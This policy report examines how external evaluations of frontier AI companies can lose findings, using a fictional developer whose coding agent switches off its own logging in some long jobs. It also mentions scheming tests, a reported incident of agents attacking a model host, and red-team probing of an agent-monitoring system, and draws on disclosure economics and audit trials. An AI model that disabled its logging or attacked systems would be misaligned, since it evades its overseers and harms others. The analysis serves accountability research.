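# Repeated external evaluation of frontier AI companies without a company veto

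## What external evaluation is and where a finding can be lost

External evaluation is the testing of an AI company's models or safety practices by people the company does not employ. This report concerns frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Evaluators try to find out what a model can do (help with a cyberattack, say, or work for hours without supervision), whether it does things nobody asked it to do, and whether the company's safeguards would catch it if it did. Governments, customers and the public want the results because otherwise they would have to rely on the developer's word.

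The evaluator, however, needs the developer's cooperation for most of this. Developers share unreleased models, internal documents and staff accounts under private contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these contracts as bespoke, with terms that outsiders rarely see, and adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A company that can stop an evaluator from publishing a conclusion, whether by contract or in practice, has a veto. Deleting a contract clause is not enough to remove the veto, because a damaging result can be lost long before anyone writes a conclusion that the company might want to block.

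### Who evaluates, and what the work amounts to

The best-known non-profit in the field is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It runs mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend), started under a non-profit sponsor but now belongs with the commercial firms. In January 2026 it announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, with outside investors and a team building products to monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026).

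Governments have their own evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which connects such bodies, has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. A state institute can draw on national security knowledge that a private tester lacks. But UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, warned against reading too much into the institute's tests because the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe.

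These organisations produce several kinds of work under different names, and the differences affect what a reader may conclude. An evaluation is a measurement in which the evaluator sets a model tasks, or probes a safeguard, and reports what happened. METR did this before the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and labels the result on its website as a partnership. It labels its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement.

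In a review, the reviewer reads a document the company has written and judges whether the evidence in it supports the conclusion. A reviewer can agree with the conclusion and still find that evidence inadequate. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research, it judged that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The report relied heavily on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A reader who saw only that agreement would have missed METR's criticism of the report.

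An audit is more demanding than either. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. By their definition, which requires deep access to non-public information, frontier AI auditing did not exist as of December 2025. Yet they also count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, so this classification is not entirely independent.

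### The starting point in 2023

In 2023, METR, then a project called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. In a clarification on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, as some people had come to do. The work was a set of informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no "right or responsibility to disclose our findings to anyone outside the labs", and nobody had formally agreed that its results would inform the decision to release.

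METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. In an account of the GPT-4 tests that METR quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never saw the released version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. If METR had found something alarming, it could have told only the two companies.

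Since then, METR has published dated evaluations of named models and reviews that openly fault a company's reasoning. It has also moved from evaluating single models towards evaluating whole companies. An exercise in early 2026 covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

### One finding, seven stages

Suppose a fictional developer, Tarnwick, uses its newest model as a coding agent on its own servers, and in about 8 of every 100 long jobs the agent switches off the logging that should record its actions. An outside evaluator could discover this and write it up. But the work would have to pass through invitation, scope, access, testing, drafting, company review and publication before the public could read about it, and it could go wrong at any of these stages.

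Tarnwick can prevent the evaluation by not inviting an evaluator. Participation was voluntary at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as something its member firms use "where appropriate". Outsiders would see no sign that an invitation had lapsed. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with on an unreleased model and when, and even they use code names. UK AISI assigns one code name to each main company and another to each pre-release test. This secrecy protects real commercial interests, but it also means that most of an evaluator's own staff might not learn of a cancelled engagement. Testing a released model uninvited, as METR did with DeepSeek, would not help here because the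 logging failure happens on Tarnwick's servers.

If Tarnwick does invite someone, the scope of the work may still leave the problem out. The company might offer its release candidate for tests on biological weapons and cyberattacks and not mention the agents it runs internally. Brundage and colleagues found that current assessments concentrate on models and seldom look at a developer's internal practices. Apollo Research makes a similar complaint about timing. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. Some evaluations do have the right scope. METR's *Updates* record that a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring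 its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators also narrow the scope themselves, because they lack staff or because another body already covers a subject. Readers of a published report can see what it covers, but not what the evaluator proposed and the company declined.

A finding can also be lost when the company limits access. Tarnwick might agree to tests of its internal agents and then supply only an ordinary connection to the model, with no logs or internal tools. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators work through such a connection, sending inputs and reading outputs. UK AISI says that good testing needs a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, the means to fine-tune, and regular conversations with the company's engineers. Unless the report lists the access the evaluator lacked, a clean result from shallow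 access looks to readers much like one from deep access.

The finding can be lost during testing even if everyone acts in good faith. If the agent disables logging in 8 per cent of long jobs, and the jobs are independent, an evaluator who runs ten of them has a 43 per cent chance of seeing nothing (0.92 to the tenth power). With fifty jobs the chance drops to about 1.5 per cent, but fifty long jobs take time, and the company usually sets the schedule. UK AISI's light, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the institute itself rates their accuracy as low. Its most intensive work, with expert attackers and sometimes human trials, can take several weeks. A developer that opens its model to evaluators ten days before release has more or less chosen the light tests. Outsiders could detect this only if the report gave the number of runs and the dates.

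If a finding is a result or judgement that the evaluator has written down, there are no findings up to this point. A contract that forbids the company to block findings has therefore had nothing to protect.

Suppose the evaluator ran enough jobs and is now drafting its report. At this stage, its own staff can make the result disappear. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and a writer who hopes to return next year may choose the milder of two defensible words. That choice can matter. In its reviews, METR grades a disagreement as "significant" if it creates real uncertainty but leaves the company's main conclusion standing, and as "critical" if it probably affects that conclusion. Tarnwick's logging failure could plausibly be graded either way. UK AISI drafts its reports, including the kind of headline statement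 to expect, before it receives the model, which leaves less room to soften the wording later. But only people who can read the internal draft can check the final report against it, so outsiders never see what the evaluator softened.

The company then reads the draft, with good reason, since evaluators make mistakes and drafts may contain secrets. Findings also drop out at this stage for proper reasons. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one has 9 and 3. Anthropic had revised its own report to address many of the complaints, and some of the issues in the published review were new. But readers can't tell from a shorter list whether the company fixed a problem or talked the evaluator out of mentioning it. They know about the change in this case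 only because METR put the numbers in a footnote. In its May 2026 review, METR went further and published its assessment of the report as Anthropic had first submitted it, alongside an updated version, and recommended the original. Under that practice, Tarnwick could repair its logging and get credit for the repair, and the failure would stay on the record.

A veto in the ordinary sense operates at publication. Tarnwick may have a contractual right to withhold approval, or it may keep asking for changes until the model has been on sale for months and nobody is interested. It may also publish its own summary in place of the evaluator's text. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards, the documents developers issue with new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms and sometimes do not name them. An outsider has no reason to look for a missing report unless someone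 announced the evaluation, and even then can only guess why the report is missing.

### Four powers that go by one name

Discussions of company control often treat four separate powers as one: the power to refuse entry, to limit access, to remove information from a report, and to block a conclusion. Read strictly, a company that agrees to a "non-vetoable" evaluation gives up only the power to block a conclusion. Tarnwick could sign such an agreement in good faith and still use one of the other powers to keep its logging failure out of public view.

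A developer could refuse evaluators access, this year or next. Even after accepting an unwelcome conclusion in one round of testing, it can withdraw from the next without telling the public. The old conclusion remains published, but it describes an increasingly outdated model.

Limited access arguably does more harm than silence. The evaluator is still free to publish, and it truthfully reports that it found no case of the agent disabling its logs. Tarnwick can quote that finding to customers, and the public becomes more confident than it was before the test, even though it has less reason to be.

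Redaction, the removal of information, is the hardest of these to judge because much of it is harmless. Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 sabotage report covered, among other things, how it filters training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic marked each cut in place, and METR, which had read the full text, told readers that the cuts were justified on balance. According to Sato, a METR staff member, the redactions in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and did not affect the conclusions. Readers cannot check either statement, but both come from people who saw what was missing. In the Tarnwick case, the same power could be used to cut the 8 per cent as commercially sensitive and the reference to internal servers for security. That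 would leave a statement that the model "sometimes showed undesired behaviour in some settings", which preserves the conclusion but gives nobody enough detail to act on it.

An agreement need not strip a company of all four powers. Outside access carries risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Publishing some details of a dangerous capability would help people misuse it, and a company whose participation is voluntary can always decline. The case for letting a company block a conclusion is much weaker. The usual argument is that the evaluator may be wrong, but the company can answer that with a correction to the draft or a public reply, without blocking the conclusion. A sensible agreement would therefore have Tarnwick give up the power to block a conclusion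 and keep the other three, on condition that each refusal, each limit on access and each cut is recorded publicly.

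## What readers can infer when no result is published

If an evaluator tests Tarnwick's coding agent and no report appears, a reader who notices has some reason to suspect a bad result, because a company with a good result would normally want people to see it. In the early 1980s, economists showed that, under certain assumptions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news. If those assumptions held for frontier AI, a company's veto would do little harm, because readers would infer the bad result from the missing report.

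### Why hiding a result should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality that fits what the seller has disclosed. The seller foresees this, so he discloses everything.

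If twenty developers have test results ranging from excellent to terrible, the one with the best result publishes it. Readers then lower their estimate of the other nineteen, which gives the second-best developer a reason to publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result is silent, and readers can infer why. Economists call this process unravelling. In Grossman's version, even a monopolist who will never see the customer again ends up disclosing.

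Milgrom (1981) got the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, using a game in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman can do no better than show everything.

These results depend on conditions that both authors state. One is that buyers can easily check a disclosure. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A developer's claim that its model is safe looks similarly vague, while an outside evaluator's dated report that states the number of runs and the access the evaluator had is easier to check.

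Disclosure must also cost almost nothing. If it costs something, sellers whose quality falls below some threshold stay silent, a result that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to papers by Jovanovic and Verrecchia. The 2026 paper itself studies people whose information is accurate but may be old. They pay to have it certified if it is recent enough and otherwise stay silent. Frontier models change every few months, so a developer's silence may mean only that its test covered last year's model.

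The condition that fails most badly for AI is that buyers know what information the seller has. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests a way to model a salesman who can conceal how much he knows, but does not pursue it.

### When readers don't know whether a test took place

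In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Later writers mostly cite him for the explanation that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the model, a sender with evidence can disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none, and a sender without evidence cannot prove the lack of it. Investors therefore cannot tell managers with bad news from managers with no news. They mark down every silent firm a little, and a manager whose news is bad enough prefers that markdown to disclosing it.

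Like the investors in Dye's model, readers who see no report usually cannot tell whether a result was withheld or no test was run, because evaluators keep their engagements secret.

A short calculation shows how much cover this gives. Let p be the chance, before any news, that a model has a severe problem, and let u be the chance that no test took place. Assume that testing is equally likely whether or not the model has the problem, that a test always finds it, and that the company withholds every severe result and publishes every clean one. The reader then sees nothing in two situations: nobody tested the model, which has probability u, or somebody did and found a severe problem, which has probability (1 − u)p. The total probability of silence is u + (1 − u)p. A model with a severe problem always belongs to the silent group, tested or not, so the probability of a severe problem together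 with silence is just p. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

P(severe problem, given silence) = p / (u + (1 − u)p)

With p = 0.3, a hundred models would divide as follows.

| Chance that no test took place (u) | Models never tested | Clean results published | Models with no published result | Severe problems among the silent models | Chance of a severe problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
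| 0.8 | 80 | 14 | 86 | 30 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 56 | 44 | 30 | 68% |
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Every row contains the same thirty bad models, and only the number of harmless, untested models changes. If outsiders think testing is rare (u = 0.8), silence raises a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 30 per cent to 35 per cent. A company with a severe finding would prefer that estimate to publishing the result and making the public certain of the problem. If everyone knows that a test took place (u = 0), silence does not hide the problem. Silence hides rarer problems better when outsiders think testing is rare. With p = 0.05 and u = 0.8, it raises the estimate only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

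This is the main reason to make the start of every test public, before anyone knows the result. A public record, such as a round register, lets readers tell whether no test was run or a test was run and its result was not published. If the record lists no test, the reader's estimate stays at 30 per cent. If it lists a test and no result follows, the estimate should, on these assumptions, rise to 100 per cent.

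A record of tests kept by somebody else also benefits honest companies. Without one, at u = 0.2, readers would put the chance of a severe problem in an untested model at 68 per cent, when the right figure is 30. The company cannot clear itself by announcing that it ran no test, because a company with something to hide would say the same. With the record, it can prove that it ran none, which Dye's uninformed manager cannot do. But if companies announce their tests only after seeing the results, the announcements are themselves a form of selective publication. A public start date may also let competitors guess that a new model is close to release.

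These assumptions are crude, and some of them affect the estimate considerably. Companies also leave clean results unpublished, for example because the model is out of date or nobody has had time to remove the secrets. Suppose that outsiders know about every test and that a share c of clean results is never published. The chance of a severe problem given silence is then p / (c + (1 − c)p), which is the earlier formula with c in place of u. If one in five clean results goes unpublished, the estimate for a silent company falls from 100 per cent to 68. The programme therefore has to publish harmless results, including the boring ones, as well as announce the start of each test. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an unpublished result is harmful or harmless.

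The 30 per cent figure assumes that whether a model is tested is unrelated to its condition, which is probably too generous. A developer that already suspects a problem has more reason to decline a test. If developers do decline for this reason, untested models are worse than average and their chance of a severe problem is above 30 per cent. Tests also miss some problems. If a severe problem had a 43 per cent chance of escaping notice, as Tarnwick's did in a test of ten jobs, a model with a published clean result would still have about a 16 per cent chance of a severe problem.

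### Whether readers are suspicious enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in a laboratory whether people reason as a careful reader would. One participant, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second participant, the receiver, or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If people reason as Grossman and Milgrom describe, a receiver who gets a blank message should guess 1.

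Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, and their decisions about how much to withhold were closely based on these predictions.

The game was also an easy case. Every receiver knew that the sender had seen a number, so u = 0 in the formula, the only case in which staying silent should not help the sender at all. Readers of AI evaluations must first work out whether there was a test, and they get little feedback because they seldom learn later what an unpublished report contained. These differences suggest that they would do worse than the laboratory receivers. However, the readers who matter most include regulators, journalists and large corporate customers, who read such documents for a living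 and have more at stake than a participant's fee. The experiment gives no direct evidence about them.

Even so, it would be unwise to rely on readers noticing a missing result. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. An evaluation programme could do this simply by writing "testing began on 3 March; no result published by the due date" in a cell that would otherwise be empty.

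### Publishing the best of several results

A company can also mislead readers by arranging several tests and publishing only the most flattering result, which leaves no silence for readers to notice. Even if a company tests variants of a model that are all equally good, their scores will differ because every test involves some luck. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of three will be on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of 27 about 2.0. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so most of the gain comes from the first few.

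Suppose Tarnwick's agent has a true failure rate of 8 per cent, and Tarnwick hires three evaluators who each test it on fifty jobs. The standard deviation of each measured rate is about 3.8 percentage points, so the lowest of the three will on average be around 5 per cent. Tarnwick publishes only the report with the lowest rate. Even though that report is honest and its author had complete freedom, the published rate will on average be more than a third too low.

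A reader who knows about all three evaluators can correct for this, but it misleads readers who do not know how many there were. Milgrom analysed a variant of his sales game in which the buyer can take in only a few observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer is not fooled, because he knows how many observations there were and assumes the rest were no better than the worst one shown.

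The best-documented AI example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They sampled the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, but none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its variants shortly before it released Llama 4. A provider could test many variants under anonymous labels and let the leaderboard show only the one it released.

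Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. As an experiment, they entered one of the company's models twice under different labels, without telling the operators. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators disputed much of this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does little to defend the leaderboard, because a provider that picks the best of several scores is exploiting noise. In this case, four models ranked between the two copies.

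LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another. LMArena replied that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. The two figures support this reply, since they imply standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only about 5. Cohere's identical copies had wider margins, around 20 points either way. If those are 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 10, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points by chance. The bias from luck alone therefore seems to be real but much smaller than the 100 points in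 the paper.

LMArena also argued that private testing is open to any provider and benefits everyone by helping providers find their best model. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Users do get a better model if the variants really differ and the company releases the best one. They would likewise benefit if a developer tested ten versions for safety and released the safest. But the winning score reflects both luck and quality, and readers cannot separate the two.

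Fresh votes remove the luck from a model's score by measuring the model again. Under the leaderboard policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, a model tested before release carries a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes have come in. These votes do not show what happened to the other variants. The same policy lets a provider withdraw an unreleased model during testing and has the operators send the results to the provider privately. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that the operators' first replies did not address this point, and that the hidden scores would help people judge how well the companies are doing at building useful models. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a provider may test at once.

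A safety programme could borrow from both sides by repeating the decisive test on the released model, as LMArena does, and publishing the number of variants, evaluators and attempts behind each result. Publishing these numbers is cheaper, and it gives readers the N they need.

### Selective publication in antidepressant trials

Nobody has measured how often AI companies withhold unfavourable evaluations, because nobody outside the companies has a complete list of the evaluations run. Medicine has such lists for clinical trials, and Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used one in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* to identify results that doctors had not seen.

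To sell a medicine in the United States, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it intends to rely on, then submit the results, good or bad. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched the medical literature for each trial and compared the published outcome with the FDA's judgement.

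| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 per cent, appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA counted 38 positive trials out of 74, or 51 per cent. Each drug still beat a placebo in the pooled results of all its trials. But the average effect looked 32 per cent larger in the journals than it was, and the exaggeration for individual drugs ranged from 11 to 69 per cent.

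Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were negative or questionable. Anyone who knew that a trial had taken place and could find no article about it would have been right 96% of the time to infer that its result was negative or questionable, which is close to the formula's result for u = 0. Doctors could not draw that conclusion from the journals, because the journals did not list the missing trials.

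The eleven trials in the third column were published, but in a form that, in the authors' judgement, conveyed a positive outcome the FDA had not found. A public list of trials would not have exposed this, since each trial had a published article. A reader would need the original plan or an independent analysis of the data to detect it. For AI evaluation, this is an argument for publishing the evaluator's own text instead of the company's account of it.

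Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies, journals had rejected them, or both. Their study therefore measures selective publication but does not establish who was responsible. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that reporting had improved for newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published in agreement with the FDA, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study. The sample is small, and about half the negative results were still missing or misreported, despite years of pressure for openness and laws on trial reporting, which not every sponsor obeys.

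### How far the comparison with AI goes

The incentives in AI evaluation closely resemble those in drug research. In both fields, the company with money at stake also controls the product being tested and much of what the public reads about it. Readers in both fields tend to treat the published results as the complete set. The antidepressant study also shows that selective publication can badly distort a literature without anyone forging data, even in a field whose methods are far more settled than those of AI evaluation.

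Selective publication misled doctors and patients, but the FDA had the full results before it decided whether to approve the drugs. For a frontier model, there may be no outside body with the full results, so a withheld result can be hidden from decision-makers as well as the public.

The antidepressants in the 2008 study came on to the market between 1987 and 2004, and doctors were still prescribing them when the correction appeared. If a correction to an AI evaluation took even two years, few people would still be using the model it described. AI evaluators may also withhold a report to prevent misuse, whereas publishing the results of an antidepressant trial endangers nobody. When a larger share of results go unpublished for harmless or even responsible reasons, it is harder for readers to infer why any particular result is missing.

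The most important difference is that a poorly run drug trial tends to hurt its sponsor, while a shallow safety evaluation tends to help the company. A drug trial looks for a benefit, which researchers will probably miss if they have too few patients or measure carelessly. A safety evaluation looks for a harm, which a shallow evaluation will probably miss. An AI company with a dangerous model may therefore be able to arrange a test that the model passes, register it in advance and publish it in full, whereas a drug company with a weak product had to hide its failed trials.

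## Choosing and paying an evaluator

A developer can often get a test its model will pass by choosing the tester. Without asking for a favourable report, it can invite whichever organisation has been most lenient in the past, which gives others that want an invitation a reason to be lenient too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency went to another that would give it. Banks did not need to offer bribes, because the agencies hoped for further contracts.

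### Ties between evaluator and company

Fees are the most visible tie between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Hardly anyone defends paying an evaluator more for a good result, and the published rules of OpenAI and Apollo Research forbid it. Those rules do not cover the fee for next year's work, and the company can give that work to another evaluator.

Free use of a model is worth money too, since an evaluator may need to run thousands of long jobs. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked at the schemes through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others give researchers free computing or model access. None offers long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial schemes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. One African project tested OpenAI and Anthropic models using free credits from OpenAI,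 and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but the providers could have ended its access at any time. These schemes are for general research and are not contracts for testing unreleased models, for which an evaluator has even fewer alternatives if the company refuses access.

An evaluator that relies on donations doesn't need to charge a fee, but it has to keep finding donors. METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main workstreams in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on standards for AI audits, had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched in January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that some of this money came from employees of leading AI companies. Miles Brundage, the institute's founder,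 presented these donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may well be right, but they probably also hold shares in their employers.

Shareholdings within the evaluator's own team are simpler to deal with, because the person concerned can stay out of the evaluation. Staff moves between companies and evaluators are harder to manage. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes, and METR recently hired an economist who had been a data scientist there. Such people know where problems are likely to be, and a rule against hiring them would make evaluations worse. A researcher who hopes to join the company next year is a bigger worry, and a disclosure form can't capture that hope. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and company staff share friends, professional networks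 and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator may then overlook a problem in good faith. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a forum post by a member of the AI safety community, goes further and argues that the community's work on evaluations has ended up helping the companies.

Advising a company also ties an evaluator to it. METR helps companies develop their safety policies, so it may later have to judge how well a company has followed a policy that METR helped shape. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI evaluators. The rule would matter for Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, announced in September 2026, because Accenture is a consulting firm that sells many services besides evaluation.

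### The cost of not being invited back

Suppose an evaluator has a damaging finding and can write it up bluntly or softly. Let V be what future access to the company is worth to the evaluator, and let q be the added chance of losing that access if the report is blunt. Let B be what the evaluator gains by publishing the blunt version, including its reputation, its influence on policy and its own conscience. Bluntness then has an expected cost of q times V, and the evaluator softens the report when

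qV > B

Suppose continued access is worth V = 10 to the evaluator and writing bluntly is worth B = 3. If bluntness raises the chance of losing access by q = 0.5, the expected loss is 5, which is more than 3, so the evaluator softens the report. If a multi-year guarantee of access lowers q to 0.1, the expected loss is 1 and the evaluator writes bluntly. The evaluator's choice changes at q = 0.3. The guarantee works without making anyone more honest, and the company gives up nothing by offering it unless it had intended to punish a bad report.

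The q in this calculation is the evaluator's own estimate. A company that would never retaliate may still receive softened reports if evaluators suspect it would, so a private assurance does little good. B depends on the finding. An evaluator that discovered an imminent catastrophe would have a very large B and would presumably publish even if it expected retaliation. The temptation to soften a report is strongest with moderate findings such as Tarnwick's logging failure, where the evaluator can defend either of two words.

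Large fees from the company increase V, the value of future work to the evaluator. If V is 40 instead of 10, the expected loss is 4 even at q = 0.1, and the evaluator softens the report again. An access guarantee strong enough for an unpaid evaluator may therefore be too weak for a paid one.

A guarantee of access also expires. Suppose V consists of the next five years of access, each worth 2, and the company cannot withdraw access during the guaranteed years. An evaluator that reports bluntly still has a 50 per cent chance of losing access for the remaining years.

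| Years of guarantee left | Worth of the unprotected years | Expected cost of bluntness | Report, if B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Blunt |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | Blunt |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Could go either way |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | Soft |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Soft |

An evaluator with a four-year guarantee would write freely at first and grow cautious as renewal approached. Extending the guarantee by a year before each report is due would prevent this, because three years would always remain. The extension should be automatic unless the company gives public notice that it is ending the arrangement. Otherwise the company could punish an evaluator by letting the guarantee lapse.

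Some evidence suggests that auditors behave this way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But companies that bring an agency more business may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish that the business at stake caused the larger differences. Duflo and colleagues also ran their own experiment.

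### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

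The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, for two years. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
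- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the engineers. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, a different party chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work. This cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two. The improvement therefore does not seem to have come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

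Pollution also fell at the treated plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a single package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They offer non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also argue that the rules depend on one another, because random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the measurements, and higher pay without checks still lets the factory pay the auditor on the side. They warn that the results may not carry over to other industries, but the trial is still far better evidence about auditors' incentives than anything available for AI.

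### What a small field can copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The companies would pay into a common account before testing starts, and an administrator they do not control would pay the evaluators a fee fixed in advance. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying in stages, when the evaluator has collected its data, handed over its evidence and submitted its report. The fee must be high enough to cover the work. A low fee would probably produce AI evaluations that resemble Gujarat's cheap audits, with evaluators running ten long jobs because the budget does not cover fifty.

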